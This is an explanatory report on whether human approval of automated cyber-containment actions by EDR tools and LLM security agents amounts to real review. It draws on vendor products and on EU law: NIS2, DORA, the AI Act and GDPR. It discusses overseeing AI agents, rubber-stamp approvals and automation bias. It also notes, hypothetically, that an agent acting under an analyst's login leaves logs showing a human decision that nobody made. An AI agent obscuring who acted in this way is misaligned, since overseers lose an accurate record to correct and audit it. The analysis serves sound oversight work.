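# Human sign-off for automated cyber containment: what regulators, auditors and insurers ask for, and whether it produces review

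## What is automated containment, and what does it mean for a person to sign it off?

Containment is the stage of incident response when defenders stop a computer intrusion from spreading. They may cut an infected machine off the network, disable a stolen account or block traffic to an attacker's server. Analysts used to do all of this by hand. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches laptops and servers for signs of attack, can now do much of it without them. So can managed detection and response (MDR) firms, which run such software for customers. The newest tools are security agents, which use a language model to investigate alerts and propose or take containment actions.

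Containment also causes damage, because a machine cut off from the network does no work and a locked-out administrator cannot repair anything. Many firms therefore want a named person to approve the action, and their software records the approval. That record is a sign-off. It differs from a review, in which someone with the time, knowledge and authority to refuse the action first examines the evidence.

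### What the actions interrupt

The common actions differ in how much they stop and in how cleanly a firm can reverse them.

| Action | What stops | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | All the machine's network traffic, except its link to the security service | An analyst releases it from the console |
| Disable an account | Every sign-in with that account, including its rightful owner's | An administrator re-enables it |
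| Revoke sessions | The renewal of logins that are already open | The user signs in again |
| Block traffic | Connections to or from an address, or out of one machine | An analyst removes the block, or it lapses |

Isolation can be hard to reverse, although it looks like the easiest of these actions to undo because release takes one button. *Take response actions on a device*, Microsoft's manual for its Defender software, describes the complications. Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, Microsoft's system for hosting virtual machines, cuts off every virtual machine on it. Devices that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from isolation. If an isolated Windows machine stops responding, an administrator has to force it back online with a downloaded script that works only on that device and expires after three days. Defender can partially isolate a few machines that the whole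 network depends on, such as the domain controllers that check everyone's logins, by blocking only certain ports and directions of traffic.

Defender can also "contain" a user, which is milder than disabling the account. The account stays active in the company directory, but protected machines refuse its network logons and end its remote sessions. The restriction lifts automatically within five days. Even disabling the account may not remove an intruder immediately, because a cloud login leaves behind an access token, a digital pass that applications accept without asking for the password again. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that defenders can revoke the token that renews a login but not the access token itself, which lasts an hour by default. An intruder may therefore keep working for some time after the log shows a successful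 cut-off.

### From alert to log entry

In Defender, an alert creates an incident, which can start an automated investigation. The investigation gives each piece of evidence a verdict of malicious, suspicious or no threat found, and the software picks a matching action. Microsoft explains that the action then runs at once or waits for the security team, depending on the customer's settings. Either way, it appears on a console page called the Action center.

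Microsoft has published the timings of one case, at the direct-selling company QNET. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows utility to fetch the attacker's code. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software spent 102 seconds correlating them and deciding to isolate the machine, 14 seconds starting the response and 12 seconds carrying it out. The machine was off the network 128 seconds after the first alert, without any analyst taking part. This is a vendor's showcase, not a typical incident, but it shows where an approval would go. The software would have stopped at 09:25:02, after deciding to isolate the machine, and waited for a person to approve before starting the response.

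Automated response is older than language models. In the scripted kind, an engineer writes a "playbook" for a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) tool. Splunk's *Building a SOAR playbook for user initiated approval of automation* shows how to include a person in one. The playbook formats a message, displays it with a yes/no choice, and then acts on the answer. The engineer fixes both the conditions and the wording in advance. A security agent replaces part of that fixed logic with judgement. CrowdStrike, another large vendor, describes workflows that call a language model midway to interpret messy data and tailor the output to the case. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), an experimental system, writing the incident narrative took a median of only 3.78 seconds, 60% of the total response time.

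A person approving a scripted action can look up the rule that triggered it. When an agent proposes the action, the approver instead reads an explanation the agent wrote for that case, which can be wrong even if it is fluent.

### Four arrangements

A firm can require approval before each action, or let the software act unless someone vetoes the action in time. It can also let the software act and have people check its actions afterwards, or approve a whole class of actions in advance, which is called pre-authorisation.

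The most familiar form of sign-off is approval before each action. CrowdStrike ships its Charlotte AI assistant with all automated responses switched off, and the customer sets each action to run on its own or wait for a person's approval. Sophos, which sells managed detection and response (MDR), has a "Collaborate" mode in which its staff investigate but need the customer's written authorisation before they respond (*MDR threat response*).

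Defender's automatic attack disruption, the feature at work in the QNET case, acts before a person reviews the case. Microsoft claims that the detectors that trigger containment are at least 99% precise, and it lets the customer's team undo any action afterwards. Customers can exempt particular accounts and devices, though Microsoft advises against it. A customer who leaves the feature on has in effect pre-authorised a class of actions, and reviews individual cases only after the fact. Pre-authorisation and later review often overlap like this. In Sophos' "Authorize" mode, the customer also agrees once, and Sophos then contains threats as they arise and reports what it did.

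Researchers tend to limit pre-authorisation to reversible actions. *SENTINEL-RL* allows reversible containment once a second, checking agent has validated it, and holds irreversible changes for a human. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a scale of autonomy for security software. At one level, the software acts alone within a pre-authorised set of reversible actions of limited consequence, while a person can veto in real time and later audits a sample. The paper also divides "human oversight" into two jobs, that of an operator, who approves single actions, and that of a supervisor, who decides which actions need approval. Under pre-authorisation, the supervisor's decision may be the only one a human makes, perhaps months before the attack.

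The gains and losses from removing the operator are hard to measure on live networks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated them using 73 attack cases. With a person checking every alert, the simulated team contained 32 attacks at a median of 28.7 minutes and had 76 reviews a day. A second policy let the model isolate a target immediately when it was at least 80% confident of malice, and close any alert it judged benign. The median fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day, but the system contained only 17 attacks, and two of its 16 daily actions hit innocent targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. With a 95% confidence threshold, 1.3 of 14 daily actions were still wrongful. The human delays came from an assumed distribution for working hours, so the 28.7-minute median is weak evidence of response times on a real night shift. The study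 also attributes missed attacks to alerts that the model closed. A firm could grant permission to close alerts separately from permission to isolate targets.

### When nobody answers

Any arrangement that waits for a person needs a rule for silence, and products differ on it more than one might expect.

Under Defender's semi-automatic settings, actions on some or all suspicious files wait for approval. A request that nobody answers times out after seven days and counts as rejected, according to a version of Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* from about 2024. Microsoft prefers full automation, which has been the default for new customers since August 2020, and the same page reports that fully automated customers had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed. That figure compares customers who chose their own settings, and it doesn't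 count legitimate files removed by mistake.

Splunk's SOAR product assigns approvers to an asset, such as a firewall, and sends any request to change that asset to the primary approvers. If one of them refuses, the request is cancelled. If they don't respond in time, it goes to secondary approvers and then to executives. If the executives don't respond either, the request expires and the action never runs. Splunk's *Configure the response times for service level agreements* gives a default deadline of 60 minutes for high-severity events. The clock restarts at each tier, so a request with that deadline can wait about three hours before it expires.

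Sophos customers in Collaborate mode can tick a box that lets Sophos act as if fully authorised once it has phoned every listed contact without getting an acknowledgement. This is close to action unless vetoed, with the calls giving the customer a chance to veto.

Darktrace (2022) describes an incident that shows why the rule matters. A customer had set Darktrace's response software to wait for human confirmation. At 06:36 one August morning, the software proposed blocking a device's outgoing connections, but nobody confirmed the block. The malware arrived at 06:59, and staff quarantined the device by hand at 08:54, more than two hours after the proposal. Darktrace argues that the block would have prevented the whole infection. It has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the autonomous mode, but the proposal did come 23 minutes before the malware.

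### Sign-off without review

A person who responds to an approval request may not have reviewed the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration indicates. A bank could believe that a person checks each action before it runs, when in practice its system is closer to full automation with a delay. How often approvers actually review agents' actions is a separate empirical question.

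Products give the approver information to review. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automated investigation* describes a page with the alerts, the affected devices and users, and the verdict on each piece of evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks, would add the scope of the change, any failed checks, the agent's uncertainty and the conditions for rolling back. But nothing forces the approver to read any of it. Microsoft's *The Action center* explains that an approver can select several pending actions of the same type and approve them together. Splunk has an optional setting that automatically approves an action when the user who starts it is also entitled to approve it.

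The records reflect this. For an action such as isolation, Microsoft documents an entry with these main fields:

- the type of action and its scope, full or selective
- the person who requested it, the application used and a comment
- the machine's name and identifier
- the status, such as pending, succeeded or timed out
- the times of creation, last update and any cancellation

An auditor can learn from this who acted, on what, and when, but there is no field for the evidence the person opened, how long they spent on it, or whether they considered a gentler action. Reasoning could appear only in the comment, which reads "test for docs" in Microsoft's own sample entry. Google's security platform requires anyone who declines an action to give a reason, which is posted to the case (*Respond to pending actions from Your Workdesk*), though a typed reason doesn't prove that the person reviewed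 the evidence.

### The running example: a bank at 02:14

Suppose a mid-sized bank in the EU runs a security agent overnight with one analyst on duty. At 02:14 the agent reports signs of an intruder and proposes isolating a payments server and disabling an administrator's account. The analyst has five minutes to answer.

Either action could be right and still disrupt legitimate work. Isolating the server stops the payments that run through it and takes down any virtual machines it hosts. The account may belong to an intruder, or to an administrator doing maintenance at night, like the engineer in the simulation. If it is a cloud account, an intruder with a fresh access token might stay active until after 03:00 even if the analyst approves at once.

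If the analyst has not answered by 02:19, what happens next depends on a setting that somebody chose long before. Under a rule like Defender's for pending actions, the server stays connected and the request stays pending for a week. Under Splunk's default deadline, a request from a case that opened at 02:14 moves to secondary approvers at 03:14 and to executives at 04:14, then expires at 05:14. Under Sophos' opt-in, the provider phones the bank's contacts and then acts. Defender's automatic isolation would not apply to the server, because Microsoft supports it only on workstations. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reported it as a preview feature in May 2026.

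Suppose the analyst presses Approve at 02:18. The log records who approved the action, when, on which server, and that it succeeded. The entry would be the same whether the analyst had spent four minutes on the evidence or had first noticed the request ten seconds before approving it.

Three outside parties will care about that entry. The regulator wants the bank to limit the attack, keep payments running and have managers who answer for both. The auditor wants evidence that someone entitled to approve the action did so under the bank's own procedure. Before offering cover, the insurer wants to know that the bank can stop an intruder at two in the morning, and after a claim it wants to know what caused the loss.

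## Do NIS2 and DORA require a person to approve containment?

NIS2 and DORA, two EU laws that govern how firms such as the bank respond to an intrusion, do not require a named person to approve any individual containment action before it runs. Both require records, and both require senior managers to approve the arrangements under which such actions happen. NIS2, a directive adopted in December 2022, sets general cybersecurity duties (European Union, 2022). DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, sets stricter duties for finance (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2022).

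DORA comes closer to a sign-off rule because it requires firms to approve every change to their computer systems. But its technical standards let a firm approve an emergency change after making it, and it is doubtful whether isolating a server counts as a change.

### Whom each law binds

NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national law. Each member state must impose the directive's duties on its "essential and important entities", broadly the organisations above a certain size in the sectors NIS2 covers, and a national version can be stricter. For some digital businesses, the detailed requirements are the same in every member state because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) binds them directly. These businesses include cloud and data-centre providers, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and managed security service providers, the category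 that best fits an MDR firm.

DORA also applies directly. The EU has about 22,000 financial entities, according to DORA's preamble. Some small ones, such as investment firms without close links to others, follow simpler rules. For the rest, much of the detail is in the technical standards in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Banks are within NIS2's scope too, but DORA takes precedence as the more specific law.

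The bank therefore answers to its supervisor under DORA. If it hires an MDR firm, that firm has its own NIS2 duties, but the technical standards rest on the principle that a financial firm is fully responsible for its technology providers. The standards also require a clear split of security roles between the financial firm and its providers. A provider that isolates the bank's server under a standing authorisation, as Sophos can, is acting within the bank's rules, and the bank has to account for the result.

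### What managers must approve under NIS2

Article 20 of NIS2 requires a firm's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of the body must also take training. National law must make it possible to hold the management body liable when the firm infringes Article 21, which sets out what the measures must achieve. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes this as personal accountability for the body's members.

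The liability is for inadequate measures, not for a missing signature on one action. A director is probably at greater risk if the response plan depends on approval from someone who may be asleep than if an agent isolates a laptop under a plan the board has approved.

Article 21 of NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risk and to limit the impact of incidents on customers and other services. A firm has to consider the state of the art, the cost, its own size and exposure, and how likely and severe incidents would be. The ten minimum measures include incident handling, business continuity, access control and procedures for assessing whether the measures work. None of them mentions approving or automating a response. A firm can fail to limit the impact of an incident by leaving an intruder connected for three hours or by letting its software shut down a healthy server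 for a day.

Article 23 sets the reporting deadlines, which run from the moment the firm becomes aware of a significant incident:

- within 24 hours, an early warning to the national response team or authority, stating whether the firm suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could feel the effects
- within 72 hours, a notification with a first assessment of severity and impact
- within one month of that notification, a final report with the likely root cause and the mitigation the firm has applied

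The final report describes containment as an action the firm took, but the article does not list who approved it among the report's contents. A firm may still have to report an incident it contained successfully, because an incident is significant if it was *capable* of causing severe disruption or financial loss, even if it caused none.

### The annex for digital providers

The annex to the implementing regulation turns Article 21 into specific requirements, several of which concern containment. A provider must have an incident-handling policy that covers containment, and point 3.1.2 requires it to assign the roles of detecting and responding to incidents to "competent employees". This is the closest the annex comes to requiring a human in the response, but it does not require that employee to approve each action. An engineer who sets the agent's limits, watches its work and can release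 a machine from containment also has a role in the response.

Point 3.2.4 requires the provider to ensure that a "qualified and appropriate response" to alarms starts in a timely manner. "Qualified" could mean that a qualified person has to respond, or only that the response has to be adequate. The surrounding points favour the looser reading. Providers must automate their monitoring as far as feasible and assess suspicious events against criteria set in advance, as a playbook does. These points neither forbid software from starting the response nor expressly endorse it.

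Under point 3.5, the provider must respond to incidents in a timely manner and according to documented procedures, log what it does, record evidence and test the procedures at planned intervals. This gives a firm's own procedures legal weight. If a cloud provider's procedure requires an analyst to approve the isolation of a production server, and its agent isolates one without asking, the provider has arguably breached point 3.5.1, even though the annex would have allowed a procedure with no approval step. A firm that adds a sign-off rule for reassurance should be sure it can follow the rule at any hour.

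Point 6.4 covers change management, a firm's procedures for controlling changes to its systems. It applies to new releases, modifications, configuration changes and emergency changes. The provider must document each change and, depending on its risk assessment, test it and assess its likely impact beforehand. The point does not mention approval. This is probably not an oversight, because the same annex requires approval or authorisation elsewhere. The security policy must carry the date on which the management body formally approved it, and outside service providers may connect to the network only after an authorisation request and for a set time.

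If an emergency prevents the provider from following its normal procedure, point 6.4.3 requires it to document the result of the change and explain why it could not follow the procedure. The annex does not specify who writes the explanation. Point 1.2.5 requires segregation of duties only "where applicable". According to the preamble, very small firms that cannot separate conflicting duties may compensate with closer management oversight or more logging.

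### What ENISA's guidance adds

ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, published guidance on the annex on 26 June 2025, with practical advice and examples of evidence. The law firm Skadden's *NIS2 Update* (2025) describes the guidance as nearly 200 pages long and takes that length as a sign of how much documentation regulators expect.

The annex leaves out approval, but the *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025) advises firms to review and approve changes before implementing them, if appropriate through a board that weighs risk and impact. It says urgent changes may need their own "emergency intervention workflow", and that firms should apply any skipped controls immediately after an emergency change. Its examples of evidence include a log of past changes that gives the reason for the emergency, the approval, the reason for any delay and how to reverse the change.

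Its advice on incident response suggests logging the times of detection, containment and eradication, the actions taken, the scope, the root cause and the communications. The list does not include an approver, though it is expressly not exhaustive. A firm that isolates a server could therefore need to record times and actions if it files the event as incident response, and an approval as well if it files it as an emergency change.

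The guidance also suggests that firms consider SOAR-type automated response tools and choose network monitoring with automatic remediation. A footnote adds that some firms are under constant attack and "should be permitted to leverage continuous, automated and immediate responses". The footnote qualifies a list of example alarm thresholds, so it is weak support for a general right to act without approval, but it shows that ENISA did not regard waiting for human approval as the norm for every firm.

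ENISA's advice on conflicting aims is more useful than either passage. Cutting off a server may destroy evidence or stop a service that customers need. ENISA recommends a clear process for deciding between these aims, involving security, legal and operational staff, and a record of the reasons. The bank's analyst can't convene those three groups in five minutes, so the discussion has to take place earlier. The guidance therefore recommends playbooks that already contain the decisions and escalation paths. The recorded reasons would also be better evidence of a decision's quality than the approver's name.

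ENISA's guidance does not bind the bank. ENISA wrote it for the digital providers covered by the implementing regulation, and it is only advisory for them too.

### Article 9 of DORA pulls both ways

DORA gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for technology risk. Under Article 5, that body defines and approves the risk-management framework, including the response and recovery plans, and sets how much risk the firm will tolerate. As in NIS2, it approves arrangements rather than individual actions. Article 9(4) does cover individual actions, and there the law contains a tension.

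Point (b) requires sound management of the network, using techniques that may include "automated mechanisms to isolate affected information assets" during cyber-attacks. The word "may" makes automation optional, but DORA does require firms to design their network connections so that they can sever or segment them instantaneously, to prevent contagion. A firm could still require a person to approve the disconnection, but a bank that can cut its network in a second loses most of the benefit if the request waits three hours for approval.

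Point (e), on change management, requires controls to ensure that all changes to technology systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". Applied literally to containment, it would require the bank to test isolating its payments server before doing so, while the intruder still had access.

Other DORA articles favour speed. Article 11 requires firms to respond quickly and to activate containment plans without delay. Article 10 requires alert thresholds that trigger the response process, with automatic alerts to the staff in charge of it. This assumes such staff exist but does not require the response to wait for them. The technical standards add that firms must be able to handle alerts within a resolution time they set themselves, both during and outside working hours. A bank that sets a 30-minute limit for critical alerts must meet it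 even when only one analyst is on duty.

### Approval after the emergency

Article 17 of the technical standards eases the conflict by treating ordinary and emergency changes differently. For changes in general, the firm must keep the functions that approve them independent of those that request and implement them. According to the preamble, this is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and ensure that changes are evaluated objectively. For an emergency change, the firm needs procedures with adequate safeguards, and procedures to "document, re-evaluate, assess, and approve" the change after implementing it.

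So under DORA the sign-off may lawfully come after the action. A click is not enough, because somebody must re-evaluate and assess the change. Of all the approvals in the two laws, this one is the closest to a review. Unlike an analyst with five minutes to decide, the approver can by then have the forensic evidence, the list of failed payments and enough time to read both.

Article 17 neither defines an emergency nor sets a deadline for the later approval, so the bank has to write both into its procedure. A broad definition would count almost any containment as an emergency, and a long deadline would turn the assessment into end-of-quarter paperwork. A late refusal can reverse only some of the effects. The article requires fall-back procedures for aborting a change or recovering from one that went wrong, so a refusal can get the server released and the account restored. It cannot recover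 a payment that missed its deadline overnight, although it can lead the bank to correct the rule that caused the mistake.

If the isolation in the running example were an ordinary change, the analyst's approval at 02:18 might not meet Article 17's independence requirement, however carefully the analyst had read the evidence. The article requires separate functions, not just separate people. The agent that requests the isolation, the security software that carries it out and the analyst who approves it arguably all belong to one function, security operations. Approval by a second analyst on the same team might therefore not help either. Splunk's optional self-approval setting would be even harder to defend.

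The bank could argue that the agent and the analyst are separate functions, but this seems weak if the analyst's team configures the agent and relies on it to clear the queue. It would be safer to treat urgent containment as an emergency and have someone outside security operations assess it the next day.

### Is isolating a server a change?

All of this matters only if containment counts as a change. Article 17 covers changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems or "security parameters". A supervisor could plausibly treat isolation as a change to security parameters, because it works much like a new and very strict firewall rule. The preamble also warns that changes carry risk "regardless of their scale", and cutting off a payments server is a large change.

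The structure of the technical standards suggests the opposite. Article 13, on network security, requires firms to have measures to temporarily isolate parts of the network and devices "where necessary". It contains no approval step, and change management is covered separately in Article 17. DORA also separates the two, with automated isolation in point (b) of Article 9(4) and change control in point (e). Isolation is also meant to be temporary and leaves the server's software and data unchanged. Requiring a firm to test changes first makes sense for a software update, but it makes little sense when the firm needs to cut off an intruder.

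The answer may differ for other containment actions, because the standards deal with each in a different place.

| Action | Where the standards deal with it | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | Article 13(j), network security | Measures for temporary isolation where necessary |
| Block traffic | Article 13(h), network security | Set roles and steps for approving and changing firewall rules and connection filters |
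| Disable an account | Articles 20 and 21, identity and access | Procedures for deactivating accounts temporarily and revoking access, with assigned roles |
| Let the agent act without asking | Article 17, change management | Approval by an independent function |

Blocking one address is the mildest of the three containment actions, but it has the most explicit link to approval. It may mean adding a firewall rule, and the bank must have defined who approves those. Disabling an account comes under identity management, where the standards encourage automation if it is feasible and appropriate.

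Temporary isolation is better read as a security measure than as a change under Article 17. A cautious bank may still prefer to record it as an emergency change, since this adds little work. The bank can isolate first on either reading, but an emergency change needs formal approval afterwards. Only classing isolation as an ordinary change would cause a problem, because the bank would then need independent approval, and possibly testing, while the attack continued.

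### Approving a process and approving an action

DORA sets approvals at different levels. The management body approves the framework and the response plans, "appropriate lines of management" approve the change process under Article 9(4), and an independent function approves particular changes. A firm can therefore have all the higher approvals but none for a given action. Another firm can have logged approvals for many actions under a process that no manager approved. The second firm would be in the worse position, because the law requires approval of the process without exception.

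Pre-authorisation fits this structure well. During the day, after a proper discussion, the bank can decide that its agent may isolate workstations immediately but payments servers only when certain evidence is present. Switching on that permission changes a security parameter and isn't an emergency, so an independent function has to approve it before it takes effect. DORA's requirement for approval applies most clearly to automated containment here, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* assigns this same decision to a supervisor.

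It is less certain that this one approval also covers every later isolation. The bank can argue that each isolation carries out a rule it has already tested, assessed and approved. A strict supervisor could reply that point (e) covers "all changes", so each isolation needs its own approval, even if that comes afterwards. The bank could satisfy the stricter view by having someone outside security operations go through the agent's actions every morning. If that person just selects the whole list and presses Approve, the bank has at most met the formal requirement, because Article 17 also calls for a re-evaluation.

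Changes to the agent need the same treatment. Raising its confidence threshold, adding a type of action or extending it from laptops to servers changes what it may do without human approval. A bank that approved the agent in January and has since widened its permissions cannot rely on that approval.

### Names, times and the later review

DORA does not require a person to approve containment, but it does require the bank to know who did what. Article 21 of the technical standards requires firms to limit shared accounts as far as possible and ensure that users "are identifiable for the actions performed in the ICT systems at all times". Article 20 requires unique identification of systems as well as people. An agent should therefore work under its own identity. If it uses the analyst's login, the log will record its actions as the analyst's and may show that a person made a decision when nobody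 did.

The standards also require firms to log events concerning access, changes, operations and network traffic, to synchronise their clocks and to protect the logs from tampering. Firms must retain incident evidence securely. When a firm activates its continuity or response plans, DORA itself requires it to keep readily accessible records of activities before and during the disruption. None of these duties covers whether the approver examined the evidence.

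Article 13 of DORA comes closer to addressing that question. After a major incident that disrupts its core activities, a firm must review whether staff followed the established procedures and whether their actions were effective. The review must cover how promptly the firm responded to alerts, how well and quickly it did any forensic analysis, and how well it escalated the incident. On request, all but the smallest firms must tell the authorities what they changed as a result.

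An approval step could cause two problems in such a review. If the bank's procedure required sign-off and the agent acted without it, the bank did not follow its own procedure. If everyone followed the procedure but the request waited until 05:14, the bank has to explain its slow response. A procedure that specifies what happens when nobody answers protects the bank in both cases.

However, the review duty applies only after a major incident has disrupted core activities. A bank whose analysts approve hundreds of harmless isolations without reading them may never trigger a review, and nothing in Article 13 would reveal the habit until it caused or prolonged a serious disruption.

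### Faster attacks and pending amendments

What counts as "timely" depends partly on how fast attackers move. ENISA (2026) warned in July that frontier AI models, the most capable of the current generation, are shortening the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it. It expected models that anyone can download to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. CISO Community's repost of ENISA's text, *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era*, includes the view that defenders must change fundamentally to keep pace with attackers.

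Faster attacks create no new legal duty, but they affect how firms meet the existing ones. NIS2 measures must take account of the state of the art, and DORA requires containment plans that firms can activate without delay. A one-hour approval window that looked prudent when intruders took days to move through a network is harder to justify if they take minutes. The need for speed does not excuse an agent that isolates the wrong machines, since both laws also require firms to keep their services running.

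The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook*, a press release of 21 October 2026, announced that member states had agreed a position on simplifying the rules for data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council would take this position into negotiations on the final text. The position is not yet law, so firms should keep working to the current deadlines. Simpler rules would make it easier for a firm to report a containment to the authorities, but would not settle who has to approve it.

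### The bank by morning

If the agent isolated a server at 02:14 because it had found signs of an intruder, the two laws would result in different paperwork for the bank and a cloud provider.

| | Bank, under DORA | Cloud provider, under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| In place beforehand | Response plans approved by the board, a change process approved by management, independent approval of the agent's permissions | Risk measures approved by the board, an incident-handling policy, response roles assigned to competent employees |
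| In the log by morning | The alert, the action and their times, with separate identities for the agent and any analyst | The response activities and the evidence, in protected logs |
| If the firm treats isolation as an emergency change | A record that an independent function can assess and approve | The result, and the reason for not following the normal procedure |
| Report to the authorities | An initial notification if the incident is major | An early warning by 02:14 the next day if the incident is significant |
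| Afterwards | Approval of the emergency change, and a review if a major incident disrupted core activities | Notification within 72 hours, a final report a month later, and a post-incident review where appropriate |

Further standards under DORA set the bank's notification deadline. If the incident is major and affects customers' financial interests, Article 19 also requires the bank to tell those customers, without undue delay, about the incident and what it has done to limit the harm. A payments server outage that began at 02:14 could well meet both conditions by the time people try to pay their bills.

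The cloud provider's deadline runs from when it becomes aware of a significant incident, so the deadline is 02:14 the next day only if the provider became aware as soon as the alert fired. Containment can also help make an incident reportable. Under the implementing regulation, more than 20 minutes of complete unavailability is significant for trust service providers, which supply services such as electronic signatures. An agent that isolates the only server behind such a service may stop the intruder but cause an outage that the firm has to report.

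The bank's legal position depends less on whether the analyst pressed Approve than on the bank's procedures, permissions and later assessment of the action. If the analyst approved at 02:18, the log entry identifies who acted and helps to show that the bank followed its procedure. The approval may not count as independent, and if the bank treats the action as an emergency change, someone outside security operations should still assess it. If the agent acted alone at 02:14 under a permission that the bank had properly approved, the bank is in much the same position, except that the agent acted four minutes earlier and the log doesn't name an analyst.

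The hardest case to defend is inaction. The agent raised the alarm at 02:14, and the request passed from one approver to the next until it expired at 05:14 with the server still connected. Nobody made an unauthorised change or broke the bank's approval rules. But the bank had three hours' notice of an intruder. DORA required it to be able to sever the network instantly, and it had a duty to activate containment without delay.

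## Do the EU AI Act and data-protection law require human oversight of security agents?

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, requires human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk. Most security agents fall outside that class, and the oversight duties do not take effect until December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, already applies. It has no rules specific to containment, but it can restrict fully automated decisions to lock people out of accounts when the lockout seriously affects them.

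Neither law requires the bank's analyst to approve isolating the payments server at 02:14. It is less clear whether disabling the administrator's account needs approval, because that action concerns a person.

### What Article 14 asks for

The AI Act's standard for human oversight is in Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text that includes the July 2026 amendments, a high-risk system's design must let people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider, broadly the company that develops the system, must supply it in a form that enables the people in charge of oversight to:

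- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for evidence against it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button, or something similar, that brings it to a halt in a safe state

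All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

None of these abilities involves approving each action in advance. An agent could meet all five if it isolates a laptop by itself, shows its evidence and lets an analyst release the laptop or halt further actions. One that waits for approval could still fail if the analyst sees only a fluent explanation and cannot check it. The stop button raises a practical problem for containment, because halting an agent halfway may leave a healthy server cut off or an intruder connected. The provider would have to work out in advance which of these outcomes counts as safe.

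On automation bias, the EU AI Act requires only that the provider help overseers stay aware of the tendency, and a training slide might be enough to do that. The provision doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong recommendations.

Article 14 requires approval before action only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The lawmakers evidently knew how to require confirmation before action, but they did not require it for high-risk systems in general. A firm may have good reasons to make two analysts approve every containment,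 but the AI Act does not require it.

### The deployer's people and logs

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system, which in the running example would be the bank, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are close to the conditions for a review. They don't mention time, though "support" could plausibly include enough staff to give each case some attention. An analyst who understands the agent but expects to get in trouble for stopping payments at night has the competence but perhaps not the authority.

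The deployer is free to organise its own staff, so it can put one person in charge of individual actions or have a supervisor watch the agent's work as a whole, as long as it follows the provider's instructions. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association, warns that teams often assume an organisation chart is enough. It lists better evidence: a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most of that evidence would show that the bank had given someone the power to stop the agent, but not that the person had looked at the case from 02:14.

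Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. So even if the bank's agent were high-risk, much of the daily oversight would fall under the bank's existing rules.

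The logging duties have a similar limit. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the article, lists purposes for the logs, including identifying situations where the system presents a risk and monitoring how it operates. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

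*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs are not enough to comply, because they typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, whereas many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. This is a demanding reading of the law that no court has to accept, but the same gap appears in Microsoft's log entries for isolated machines.

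### Why most security agents fall outside

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment. Or it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. A stand-alone security agent would most likely qualify under Annex III, where the most relevant area is critical infrastructure.

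That category covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55* (ai-act-law.eu), in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such components as directly protecting the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety and their property. It adds that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. An agent that removes intruders from a cloud data centre's network is therefore not normally a safety component, although a fire-alarm controller in the same data centre is.

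The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the recital. Their examples of systems outside the category include an AI honeypot, a decoy that attracts attackers, which identifies and neutralises threats in real time. Because this honeypot acts on threats as well as detecting them, the example makes it harder to argue that the exclusion covers only tools that raise alerts and not those that contain attacks.

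The critical-infrastructure category is narrow in other ways too. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three conditions, all required. The system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a member state must have designated its user as a critical entity under a separate resilience directive. The same product can therefore be high-risk at one water company and unregulated at another. The bank's payments server does not meet the second condition, because the list does not include banking.

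Adding a human sign-off does not make a high-risk system low-risk. Under the Commission's draft, classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, which a sign-off does not change. Human involvement can matter under the exemption in Article 6(3), but only as evidence that the system performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a decision or improves work that a person has already finished.

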